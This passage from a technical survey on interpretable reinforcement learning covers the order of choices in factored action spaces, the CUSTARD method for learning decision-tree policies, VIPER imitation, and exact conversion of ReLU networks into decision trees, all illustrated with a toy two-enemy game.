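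If the agent chooses the target first, it picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. After A it moves with probability $0.4/0.7 = 4/7$ and attacks with probability $3/7$, and after B it always attacks. The probability of attacking A is $0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.3$ again, and the probabilities of the other three actions are also unchanged.

An agent that samples at random behaves the same under both orders, but a greedy agent, which takes the most probable option at every step, does not. If the greedy agent chooses the type first, it picks "attack", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then faces a tie between the targets, so it attacks either A or B. If it chooses the target first, it picks A and then "move", because $4/7$ is more than $3/7$. Moving towards A is also the most probable single action. The agent misses it when choosing the type first because the probability of "attack"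 is the sum of the probabilities of two less likely actions.

Kelly's agent chooses greedily, but it compares estimated values instead of probabilities. It takes the available function with the highest value, then the best arguments for that function. Kelly mentions the alternative of scoring each function together with its arguments before choosing, but does not test it in the thesis.

### Where the agent was uncertain

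A natural use for a sequence of choices is to find the step at which the agent was least sure. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 1.57 bits.

If the agent chooses the type first, with probability 0.6 for "attack" and 0.4 for "move", that choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The choice of target then has 1 bit after "attack" and 0 after "move", for an average of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.60$ bits. If the agent chooses the target first, with probability 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, that choice has 0.88 bits. The choice of type then has 0.985 bits after A and 0 after B, for an average of $0.7 \times 0.985 = 0.69$ bits.

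| Order | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, then target | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Target, then type | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.57 |

The total is a property of the policy, but how it divides between the steps depends on the order the designer chose. This is even clearer for a single action, such as moving towards A. If the action type is chosen first, the record shows real uncertainty about whether to move, then complete certainty about the target. If the target is chosen first, it shows a fairly clear preference for A, then a near-even choice between moving and attacking. The two orders therefore give opposite answers about where the agent hesitated, even though the policy, board and action are the same.

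Entropy also measures the dependence between type and target that independent heads lose. The heads' two choices have $0.97 + 0.88 = 1.85$ bits of entropy in total, 0.28 more than the original policy. This difference is the mutual information between type and target, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

In practice, networks trained with different orders may not reach the same policy. Landers and colleagues argue that a fixed order impairs learning when it doesn't match how the parts depend on one another, and that many tasks, such as controlling the signals at several road junctions, have no natural order. Their system, SAINT, treats the parts as an unordered set. It computes a vector for each part from the state, updates each vector using the others, and then picks all the parts at once. They report that SAINT consistently outperformed both independent and autoregressive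 policies across 18 environments.

SAINT removes the arbitrary order, but it also leaves no successive steps to read. Its heads receive no information about which options the others actually pick, so their choices are still independent given the state. SAINT could learn to favour one compatible combination, but it could not reproduce the table above.

### Any action as a series of binary choices

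In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2021) split every action into a series of yes-or-no choices, the smallest choices possible. They give each action a code of $d$ binary digits, one for each choice. In the two-enemy game, two digits are enough: 00 for attacking A, 01 for attacking B, 10 for moving towards A and 11 for moving towards B. If the number of actions is not a power of two, they add copies of existing actions until it is.

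The agent then outputs one digit at a time. After the first digit, nothing happens in the game, and the agent receives a reward of 0 and the same observation as before. After the last digit, a decoder looks up the action and carries it out, and the agent receives the real reward and the next observation.

This makes every turn $d$ steps long, so the discount has to change. With the original factor $\gamma$ applied at every digit, future rewards would shrink far too quickly. Majeed and Hutter therefore use

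$$\lambda=\gamma^{1/d}$$

so that $d$ digits together discount the future by $\lambda^d=\gamma$, as one turn did before. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two digits, $\lambda \approx 0.949$.

They then prove what a half-finished action is worth. If the agent has chosen the first $i$ digits in state $s$, and acts optimally from then on, the value is

$$\breve Q^*(s,x_1\dots x_i)=\lambda^{\,d-i}\max_{a\ \text{starting with}\ x_1\dots x_i}Q^*(s,a)$$

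Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the original Q-value of action $a$ under the best possible policy. The value of a partly chosen action is the Q-value of the best action that can still be reached from it, reduced slightly for the remaining digits. Once the code is complete, its value equals the original Q-value.

Suppose the Q-values are 0.8 for attacking A, 0.5 for attacking B, 0.6 for moving towards A and 0.9 for moving towards B. The first digit chooses between attacking and moving. "Attack" is worth $0.949 \times 0.8 \approx 0.76$, and "move" is worth $0.949 \times 0.9 \approx 0.85$. The agent picks "move" because the best available action is moving towards B. Moving is not better in general, since moving towards A is worse than attacking A.

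These values also avoid the problem with greedy choice. Each option takes its value from the best action it leads to, so picking the highest-valued option at each step leads to the best action, whatever the order of the steps. If the first digit chose the target instead, B would be worth 0.85 and A 0.76, and the agent would still end up moving towards B. An option's probability, by contrast, is the sum over all the actions it leads to, which is why "attack" was more probable than "move" earlier. Greedy choice is only guaranteed to find the best action when the values are exact and optimal, and a network's estimates may be inaccurate.

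The two versions of the problem are equivalent. A policy for the binary version defines a policy for the original, where each action's probability is the product of the probabilities of its digits. If the binary policy comes within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, the policy it defines comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the original. In the example, coming within 0.095 in the binary version guarantees coming within 0.1 in the original. If the current observation is enough to predict what follows each action in the original, then the observation and the digits chosen so far are together enough in the binary version.

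Majeed and Hutter wanted to limit how many states a general learning method needs. The earlier bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, while theirs grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. They ran no experiments, and they caution that even the improved bound is huge for realistic settings.

The proof works for any code. For example, the first digit could group attacking A with moving towards B, and the other two actions together. The agent would lose no reward, but its first choice would not match any decision a person would recognise. An exact decomposition therefore may not be readable, so the designer has to choose a code whose digits represent choices people can understand.

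### Comparing the designs

In June 2026, Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, published a broad comparison of ways to split an action. They tested six:

- a single output for every complete action;
- a separate, independent network for each part;
- independent heads on a shared network;
- heads whose estimated values add up to a total;
- heads whose values a further network combines, so that raising one never lowers the total;
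- autoregressive choice.

Flavin and Sen combined these with three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and with actions made of discrete options, continuous quantities or both. They ran the main tests in four small environments, including a lunar lander and a shooting task. In one version of the shooting task, the parts depend on each other, because a shot counts only if the agent both selects a target and aims at it. In another version, the best choice of each part does not depend on the other. After excluding combinations that could not work, they had 220 configurations and ran each five times, for 1,100 runs.

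Autoregressive choice performed best overall, though it was slower because the heads must run one after another. But with PPO, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, independent heads did better if a second network estimated each part's contribution to the return. Flavin and Sen suspect that passing randomly sampled choices from head to head adds noise that this kind of algorithm is sensitive to. For most purposes, they recommend heads that share a network and whose values are added together, which performed competitively with much less computation.

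The autoregressive agents also used a separate network for each part of the action, so their advantage over agents with heads on a shared network may come partly from size. Comparing them with separate independent networks is fairer in this respect.

Flavin and Sen do not establish whether the order of the parts strongly affects performance, so their results do not show how much the problem with greedy choice matters in trained agents.

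Nearly all the evidence in this area is about performance. Bamford and Ovalle, Janisch and colleagues, Landers and colleagues, Kelly, and the two StarCraft papers from 2017 and 2023 evaluated their agents by reward, games won or problems solved. None of them measured whether a person could understand the agent better from its sequence of choices.

Flavin and Sen's main comparison also measures only performance, but they include one small test of interpretability. They built a task with two heads in which the state determines which head matters. A correct output from that head adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 1, while any nonzero output from the other head subtracts 0.1. The part of the action that matters in each state is therefore known in advance.

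One measure of each head's importance was the difference between the estimated values of its best and worst options. It tracked which head actually mattered, with a correlation of about 0.97. A second measure, based on how sensitive the total value was to each head, worked equally well for training the agent but did not reliably show which head mattered. Two versions of an agent can therefore perform equally well even though only one provides a usable explanation.

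The test was run on a task where the two parts of an action do not depend on each other. It shows which part affected the reward, but not whether choosing one part changed the choice of the other. To find that out, an experimenter would have to overwrite the first part and see whether the second changes. If the agent chooses the type first and follows the policy in the table, replacing "attack" with "move" should raise the probability of picking A from 0.5 to 1. With independent heads, the probability would stay at 0.7.

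## Training an agent to question the state before it acts

A record such as "move, towards A" shows what an agent chose but not what information about the state it used. Tests on the state can provide this information, as long as the agent relies on them. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) ensures this by hiding the state from the agent at the start of every turn. The agent can then either act or take a small penalty to compare one feature of the state with a threshold. It learns which comparisons are worth the penalty, and its finished policy is exactly a decision tree.

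A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task. It specifies the task's states, actions and rewards, and the rules for moving from one state to the next. Topin and colleagues build a larger MDP around the original one, which they call an iterative bounding MDP, and train the agent on it using a procedure they call CUSTARD.

### Bounds, questions and penalties

The state must consist of separate features with known ranges, such as an enemy's health and its distance. For simplicity, each feature runs from 0 to 1. For every feature $c$, the larger task adds a lower bound $c^l$ and an upper bound $c^h$ on the feature's value, given the comparisons so far. At the start of a turn, the bounds are 0 and 1.

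Besides the game's own actions, the agent has information-gathering actions, or questions for short. A question $\langle c, v\rangle$ names a feature and a position $v$ between its current bounds. The actual threshold is

$$v_p = c^l + v\,(c^h - c^l)$$

If the feature's value is at most $v_p$, the upper bound drops to $v_p$; otherwise, the lower bound rises to $v_p$. Asking a question doesn't change the game state. When the agent takes a real action, the game advances and the bounds on every feature reset to 0 and 1, so the agent must ask again next turn, even about features that stayed the same.

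In the simpler version of the method, $v$ can take $p$ evenly spaced values. With $p = 3$, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a state with ten features allows 30 questions. In another version, the agent can choose any $v$ between 0 and 1.

The agent receives a fixed reward $\zeta$ for each question, usually −0.01 in the experiments, to discourage needless questions. If two questions raise the expected return from 0.5 to 0.9 before penalties, asking them is worthwhile when $\zeta$ is −0.01 but not when it is −0.25.

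Questions take up steps, as Majeed and Hutter's binary digits do, so discounting every step equally would shrink future rewards too fast. Their correction does not work here because the number of questions can vary from turn to turn. Topin and colleagues therefore apply the game's discount factor $\gamma_b$ after a real action and a second factor $\gamma_w$, equal or close to 1, after a question. With $\gamma_b = 0.9$ and $\gamma_w = 1$, a reward one turn away keeps 0.9 of its value however many questions the agent asks first. If every step were discounted by 0.9, five questions would reduce that to $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

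### Why hiding the state produces a tree

If the policy receives only the bounds, its choices form a tree. The bounds are the same at the start of every turn, so the agent always begins with the same question, which is the root. The answer can only be yes or no, so only two sets of bounds can follow, and each leads to one particular next question or action. The branching continues until the agent takes a real action, which is a leaf. Two states with the same answers get the same action because the agent can't tell them apart.

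If the policy also received the raw state, it could compute the best action directly from it, using any calculation the network can perform. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, point out that such an agent would have no incentive to ask anything. It could also ask whether A's health is below 0.5 and then ignore the answer. Hiding the raw state prevents the policy from bypassing the questions in this way.

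Besides seeing only the bounds, the policy must have no memory and must not choose at random, according to an earlier paper, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023). An agent that remembered last turn's answers could start this turn with a different question, and an agent that chose at random could follow the same answers with different actions, so neither would match a single fixed tree.

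This is close to the strict chain described earlier, because the current bounds contain everything the agent has learned this turn, and they alone determine what it does next. Unlike in that chain, the state still affects every answer. If an experimenter overwrites one answer, the agent moves to the other branch, but its later questions still receive true answers about the state. Anyone with the tree can predict what the agent will do.

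### Extracting the tree

The trained policy may be a neural network, but a short recursive procedure turns it into an explicit tree:

1. Give the policy a set of bounds, starting with 0 and 1 for every feature.
2. If the policy returns a real action, make a leaf with that action and stop.
3. If it returns a question $\langle c, v\rangle$, compute $v_p$ and make a node that tests whether $c \le v_p$.
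4. Make two copies of the bounds. In one, lower the upper bound of $c$ to $v_p$. In the other, raise the lower bound of $c$ to $v_p$.
5. Run the whole procedure on each copy, and attach the results as the "yes" and "no" branches.

Suppose an agent in the two-enemy game can ask about A's health and A's distance, and every question splits the current range in half ($v = 0.5$). The procedure might receive these responses from the policy:

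| Call | Bounds on health | Bounds on distance | Policy's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ask about health | test: health ≤ 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | ask about distance | test: distance ≤ 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | attack A | leaf |
| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | move towards A | leaf |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ask about health | test: health ≤ 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | move towards A | leaf |
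| 7 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 1 | attack B | leaf |

In call 5, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.75$, because the lower bound has risen to 0.5. The finished tree has three tests and four leaves.

Suppose that during play, A has health 0.6 and distance 0.3. The agent checks whether A's health is at most 0.5. It isn't, so the lower bound rises to 0.5. The agent then checks whether A's health is at most 0.75. It is, and the agent moves towards A. The two checks carry a total penalty of 0.02, and the bounds then reset. The agent didn't check A's distance on this turn, so distance had no influence on the choice.

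The procedure checks the policy's action at every set of bounds the policy could reach, without playing the game or sampling states, so the tree and the policy agree everywhere. A surrogate's fidelity, by contrast, is estimated from a sample. The procedure fails only if some branch never reaches a real action, which would make it run forever. Limiting the number of consecutive questions prevents this.

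### The learning target

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the value of the next state, but in this task the agent sees the same bounds, 0 and 1, after every real action. Suppose moving towards A sometimes leads to a state worth 0.9 and sometimes to one worth 0.1. The two states look identical at the start of the next turn, so the agent would value both at some average, such as 0.5.

Topin and colleagues change the target so that a real action looks ahead to the next real action:

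$$\text{target for a real action} = r + \gamma_b \max_{a' \in A_b} Q(\ell', a')$$

$$\text{target for a question} = \zeta + \gamma_w \max_{a'} Q(b', a')$$

Here $A_b$ is the set of real actions, $\ell'$ is the set of bounds at which the agent will next take a real action, and $b'$ is the set of bounds just after the question. By the time the agent reaches $\ell'$, it has learned something about the new state from its questions.

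Finding $\ell'$ means simulating the next turn's questions, which roughly doubles the computation. Topin and colleagues avoid this with a second value function, $Q_o$, which they call omniscient because it receives both the raw state and the bounds. They use the ordinary $Q$, which receives only the bounds, to choose the next step, and $Q_o$ to estimate that step's value in the actual state. Both functions then learn from the same target. If moving towards A brings no immediate reward and $\gamma_b = 0.9$, the target is 0.81 when the next state is worth 0.9, and 0.09 when it is worth 0.1.

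The omniscient function also speeds up learning. Without it, information about a reward moves up the tree one question at a time. In the version based on PPO, an actor-critic method, the policy network (the actor) takes only the bounds as input, while the value network (the critic) takes both the bounds and the full state. After training, the agent uses only the part that takes the bounds alone, so access to the full state can influence its choices only through the tree it learned.

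### How the trees performed

Topin and colleagues compared CUSTARD with VIPER, which first trains an unrestricted expert policy and then fits a tree to imitate it. One of VIPER's experts was a neural network, and the other was an exact solution computed backwards from the end of the task. They tried CUSTARD with two methods that use neural networks, DQN and PPO, and with MFEC, which estimates values from the most similar past experiences. They ran 50 trials in each of three environments:

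- In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. The trees could be at most two questions deep.
- In PrereqWorld, the agent makes a goal item that requires other items. The main version has seven items, and the best possible total reward is −4.
- In PotholeWorld, the agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. Lane 1 pays 10% less per unit, but the other lanes contain potholes that cost 5 each.

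The table gives average rewards and tree depths, where depth is the largest number of questions before an action.

| Method | CartPole reward | PrereqWorld reward | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld reward | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, network expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, exact expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.72 | −4.08 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
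| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.32 | −4.04 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD with MFEC | 200.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

In PrereqWorld, the best version of CUSTARD earned the same reward as VIPER with about two fewer questions. Topin and colleagues found that CUSTARD produced smaller trees than VIPER with four or more items, and that its advantage grew as items were added. They attribute this to the expert that VIPER copies, which is not constrained to be simple and so includes needless detail. Some of that detail was arbitrary, because the exact expert chose at random between equally good actions in this environment.

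An agent that never left lane 1 in PotholeWorld would earn about 45, so VIPER gained little from its six to nine questions. CUSTARD with MFEC came much closer to the ideal of 50, but its trees were the deepest. CUSTARD with PPO barely improved on staying in lane 1.

Another test in PotholeWorld limited the depth of the trees. CUSTARD only has to forbid further questions after a set number, so the agent learns the best policy it can within the limit. CUSTARD earned more reward than VIPER at the depths tested. With too few questions to locate the potholes, CUSTARD stayed in lane 1, while VIPER kept imitating an expert that could avoid them. The penalty for hitting one pothole equals the total reward gained by avoiding lane 1 for the whole road. Topin and colleagues designed the environment so that shrinking the best large tree would not produce the best small one, and the size of CUSTARD's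 advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

The strongest results came from MFEC, which is not a neural network. Topin and colleagues tried learning rates for it one at a time until training converged, and trained it for a million episodes on both CartPole and PotholeWorld. The method could therefore find good trees with suitable settings, but these results do not establish how reliably it would on a new task.

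### Why training often fails

In 2023, Kohler and colleagues tested reliability on tasks small enough to solve exactly. Each task had 16 data points with two features, and the agent had to put each point into one of two classes. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and the next point was random. Two questions were always enough to classify a point. Each question earned 0.5, which was still less than a correct label earned.

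They trained two actor-critic methods, the PPO version of CUSTARD and a similar version of TRPO, five times on each of seven tasks. Neither consistently found the best tree. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier report by the same researchers, found that the DQN version was unreliable too.

To find the cause, Kohler and colleagues replaced both neural networks with exact tables, and the method then consistently found the best tree. When they put a network back in place of the policy table, learning stalled at a worse tree after a few updates. With a network in place of the value table, some runs succeeded, but many did not. On these tasks, the failures therefore came from the networks' approximations rather than from the theory behind the method.

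PPO often produced a tree with no questions. A question helps only if the agent uses the answer well, which it has not yet learned to do early in training. Acting immediately looks better at that stage, so the agent asks less and less often. The updates are also weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so a question that has become rare is unlikely to become common again.

The 2026 paper by Kohler and colleagues moves from classification to a task with consecutive decisions and identifies a deeper problem. The agent sees only part of the state, a condition called partial observability. Agents usually cope by remembering what they saw earlier, but an agent that must correspond to a tree cannot use memory. Even when all the rules of the task are known, finding the best policy without memory or randomness is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving every case.

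Their example is a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. The agent only needs to ask whether it is in the left column. If it is, it should go right, and otherwise it should go down. In the top right cell, going down immediately would be better than asking, but the agent does not know where it is at the start of a turn. The value of going down without asking therefore depends on how often the agent starts a turn in each cell, which depends on the rest of its policy. When the agent improves one choice, the correct values of its other choices can change.

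Kohler and colleagues trained agents with many combinations of settings. Q-learning found the one-question tree only 3% of the time. With access to the full state, the same algorithm found the best policy 50% of the time. Results improved when a second value function had access to the full state during training, as in CUSTARD, but success was still rare. The 3% is an average over good and bad settings, whereas Topin and colleagues reported results for settings that had worked, so both sets of results can be right.

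The grid experiments also used a single discount factor, so a question delays reward even when it carries no penalty. An agent at the goal that asks before every action collects the reward only half as often. The best policy therefore asks nothing unless questions earn a positive reward. Topin and colleagues' second discount factor would make the one-question tree much more attractive, and learning might then succeed more often. But the single discount factor cannot fully explain the failures, because Kohler and colleagues also used it in a small classification task, where the algorithms consistently found the best tree.

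Classification is easier because the agent's answer doesn't affect which data point comes next. The distribution of states within any set of bounds therefore stays fixed, and the task can be rewritten as one without hidden information. No general way is known to do this when actions affect later states, as they do in most of reinforcement learning.

For some rewards per question, the best memoryless policy in the grid is to move right or down at random, which eventually reaches the goal without asking any questions. Actor-critic methods can learn such random policies, but an ordinary decision tree can't represent them.

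### Other ways to learn a tree directly

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability is a poor research direction. They recommend either imitation or trees with a fixed shape, where the designer chooses the number of layers of tests and training determines the features, thresholds and actions.

Standard training methods adjust a policy in small steps, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually changes no action and occasionally switches one abruptly. *SPOT* (2025) identifies these jumps as a central obstacle. It adds that one cannot simply fit a tree policy to a fixed set of examples, because the policy's choices affect which states the agent reaches.

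One solution is to soften the tests during training. A soft test gives some weight to both branches, and the policy averages the leaves using those weights. Saulières describes how researchers then convert the soft tree into an ordinary one that people can read. This conversion can change the policy, so the readable tree may only approximate the one that was trained. Suppose a soft test gives the "yes" branch a weight of 0.55, and the leaves attack with probability 0.6 after "yes" and 0.1 after "no". The soft tree attacks with probability $0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.375$, so it usually moves. The converted tree follows the "yes" branch and attacks with probability 0.6.

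*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead trains ordinary yes-or-no tests directly, which avoids the conversion. According to Kohler and colleagues, direct training often needs extra techniques, such as changing the amount of data per update, to match imitation. A tree with a fixed shape may also be too small to represent a good policy, or so large that someone has to prune it afterwards. When the rules of a task are fully known, researchers can search for a small tree by planning or by formal methods, as in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025).

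### What the questions leave out

A tree extracted from a CUSTARD agent describes the agent's behaviour exactly, including in situations that never came up in testing. It also shows which features cannot have affected a choice. But it does not explain why the agent checks a particular feature or uses a particular threshold.

In PotholeWorld, for example, the state contains only the agent's position on the road, so the agent cannot see potholes and learns where they are from the penalties. The finished tree might have the agent take lane 2 between positions 17 and 19 without showing the two potholes in lane 3 that make this sensible. A reader who had only the tree would know what the agent does at every position but not why.

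A threshold can also reflect the designer's choice. In CartPole, Topin and colleagues treated the pole's angle as lying between −0.14 and 0.14, and the DQN and PPO versions had three possible thresholds per question. The agent's first question about the angle could therefore use only −0.07, 0 or 0.07, so a threshold of 0.07 in the tree would not mean that the pole becomes hard to balance at exactly that angle. With much wider limits, PPO produced deeper trees.

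Readers should be similarly cautious when interpreting the order of the questions. Many trees can produce the same behaviour, and the penalty favours the one that needs the fewest questions on average. A question may come first because it often makes others unnecessary, even if a later question matters more in a dangerous situation.

A tree that represents a policy exactly can still grow too large to read. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that in a flat maze with $k$ rectangular obstacles, a tree of depth $O(\log k)$ can always represent an optimal policy. The tree first locates the agent among the lines that run along the obstacles' edges, then compares the lengths of routes through nearby corners. With 100 obstacles, about 16 questions are enough to locate the agent, but it could be in any of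 about 40,000 regions, so a person could follow any one decision but not read the whole policy. The route comparisons also combine several features in one test, which makes them harder to read than a threshold on a single feature.

Researchers usually measure readability by size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), for example, treats smaller trees as more interpretable. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that studies with human readers are costly, which helps explain why researchers rely on size instead. Topin and colleagues reported the depth and number of nodes of their trees but did not test whether people understood them.

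A small tree can also be hard to understand if its features mean nothing to a reader. Health, distance and position are meaningful, but many agents receive images, where each feature is the brightness of one pixel. A tree with three questions could describe such an agent exactly. A person could learn from it that the agent turns left whenever a certain pixel is darker than 0.4 and still not know what was in the image.

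## Turning a trained network into a decision tree

CUSTARD produces a tree by training a new agent. To explain a network that already plays well, researchers have to derive the tree from it. They can train a tree to imitate the network's actions, or rewrite the network's arithmetic as a tree that computes exactly the same thing. An imitation tree can be small enough to read, but its tests may not match anything inside the network. An exact conversion takes its tests from the network's own units, but the tree soon becomes too large to read.

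### Imitating the network

The simplest way to imitate a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. However, the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead to states the network never visited. The tree has no examples of what to do there, so one mistake can lead to many more.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with VIPER, the method that Topin and colleagues compared with CUSTARD. It has four steps:

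1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state with the action the network took.
2. VIPER draws a sample of these examples, favouring states where a mistake could be costly, and fits a decision tree to the sample.
3. The tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, VIPER records what the network would have done there, and adds this to the earlier examples.
4. VIPER repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

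Letting the imitator play and the expert label its states is an older idea, from a method called DAgger. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. The weight of a state is the gap between the Q-value of the network's choice and that of the worst action:

$$w(s)=Q(s,\pi(s))-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose that in one state of the two-enemy game, the network's choice is worth 0.9 and the worst action is worth 0.5, so the weight is 0.4. In another state, the agent's unit is close to death. The network's choice is still worth 0.9, but the worst action is worth −1, so the weight is 1.9 and VIPER draws this state almost five times as often. If a network outputs only probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

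Bastani and colleagues use a corridor-like example to show why counting mistakes is not enough. The expert walks left for a long way, turns off just before the end, and collects a reward of, say, 300. At the right-hand end is a reward of slightly more than 299. A policy that always goes left copies the expert at every step except the turn, so it has higher fidelity than one that always goes right, which differs from the expert at almost every step. Yet the policy that always goes right earns nearly as much as the expert, while the other earns nothing.

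"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves that with VIPER's weighting of states, an imitator that is accurate in the critical states loses reward at most in proportion to the length of the game. The earlier guarantee for DAgger allowed the loss to grow with the square of the length. But the new proof requires a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic.

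In the Atari game Pong, the network achieved the maximum score of 21. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match it, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, so the last point required a tree six times as large. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. They can also be very large. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

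The Pong network received images, but the tree received measurements such as the ball's position and velocity. A test of the ball's velocity in the tree therefore can't be an exact copy of a step in the network. The network may compute something equivalent from the images, but the tree's success doesn't show that it does.

### Converting the network exactly

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it outputs 0. For a given set of "on" units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A tree can find the right formula by testing whether each unit is on, one unit at a time.

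Suppose a small network in the two-enemy game receives A's health $h$ and distance $d$, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$u_1=\max(0,\,1-h-d),\qquad u_2=\max(0,\,h-d),\qquad y=2u_1-u_2-0.2$$

The agent attacks A if $y$ is positive and moves towards A otherwise. Testing whether each unit is on gives a tree with four leaves:

| Is $1-h-d>0$? | Is $h-d>0$? | Formula for $y$ | Action |
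|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $-0.2$ | move |
| No | Yes | $d-h-0.2$ | move |
| Yes | No | $1.8-2h-2d$ | attack if $h+d<0.9$ |
| Yes | Yes | $1.8-3h-d$ | attack if $3h+d<1.8$ |

If A has health 0.6 and distance 0.2, both units are on. The last row gives $y = 1.8-1.8-0.2=-0.2$, so the agent moves. The network gives the same result, $2\times0.2-0.4-0.2=-0.2$, and the two agree for any other values of $h$ and $d$.

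These tests describe real events in the network, so an experimenter can intervene on them. Setting $u_2$ to 0 by hand changes the network's output to $2\times0.2-0.2=0.2$, and the agent attacks. The tree predicts this, because changing the second answer to "no" leads to the third row, where $y$ is also 0.2. A VIPER tree can't predict the effect of such an intervention, because its tests don't correspond to any known part of the network that an experimenter could overwrite. The order of the two tests is still arbitrary, even in the exact tree, because the network computes both units at the same time.

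In a network with several layers, each later test depends on the answers to the earlier ones. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, track this with a matrix for each layer:

$$D_0=W_0,\qquad D_i=W_iA_iD_{i-1}$$

Here $W_i$ contains the network's weights, and $A_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying the matrices in this way rewrites a later unit's sum in terms of the original input $x$, so the test for unit $j$ in the next layer is whether $(D_i x)_j>0$. The test for a given unit can therefore differ on every branch.

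*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses such an equivalence to turn reinforcement learning policies into programs. Monke and colleagues extend the conversion to networks for images and sequences. Their method can also handle units with a curved response by approximating the curve with straight pieces, but the tree is then approximate and has more branches.

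### How quickly the exact tree grows

Each additional ReLU can double the number of leaves. Two units give up to 4 leaves, and Monke and colleagues' example network, with layers of two and three units, gives up to 32. Ten units give up to 1,024, twenty give up to about a million, and 64 give up to about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

Many of these combinations may be impossible. With two input features and one hidden layer, each unit splits the space of states along a straight line, and $n$ lines divide it into at most $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ regions. Ten units produce at most 56 regions, and twenty at most 211. But the limit rises steeply with the number of features. Each test also uses a weighted sum of several features, which a person reading the tree would have to interpret at every step.

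This growth also shows how compact a network is compared with the equivalent tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, point out that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. They use this to train very large trees in the form of small networks.

Monke and colleagues' algorithm reduces the time and memory the conversion needs, but they expect difficulties with more complex networks and with images. Because the trees may be too complex to understand, the researchers also use them to calculate how important each feature is. These scores are based on the network's exact formulas, but they are a form of feature attribution and don't give the reader a sequence of tests.

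Monke and colleagues compared their tree-based scores with those from common attribution methods, including SHAP, which credits each feature with its average effect on the output as features are added in different orders. The methods disagreed, and only the tree-based scores gave the expected result where the right answer was known. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings, so such a comparison can favour whichever meaning a researcher prefers.

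### Different trees for the same network

Two imitation trees can match a network equally well and still give different explanations. Suppose that in recordings of the two-enemy game, enemy A is always close when it is weak and far away when it is healthy. One tree outputs "attack A" when A's health is at most 0.5, and another does so when A's distance is at most 0.5. Both have a fidelity of 1 on this sample. The trees disagree when A is weak but far away, and only the network's action in such a state can show which tree imitates it better.

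More data can't always show whether a tree's reasons match the network's. Suppose the network attacks when A is both weak and close, and moves otherwise. A tree that tests health first and a tree that tests distance first both choose the same action as the network in every possible state. If A is healthy and far away, both trees choose to move after one test, the first because A is healthy and the second because A is far away. Comparing actions can't determine which of these reasons, if either, was the network's.

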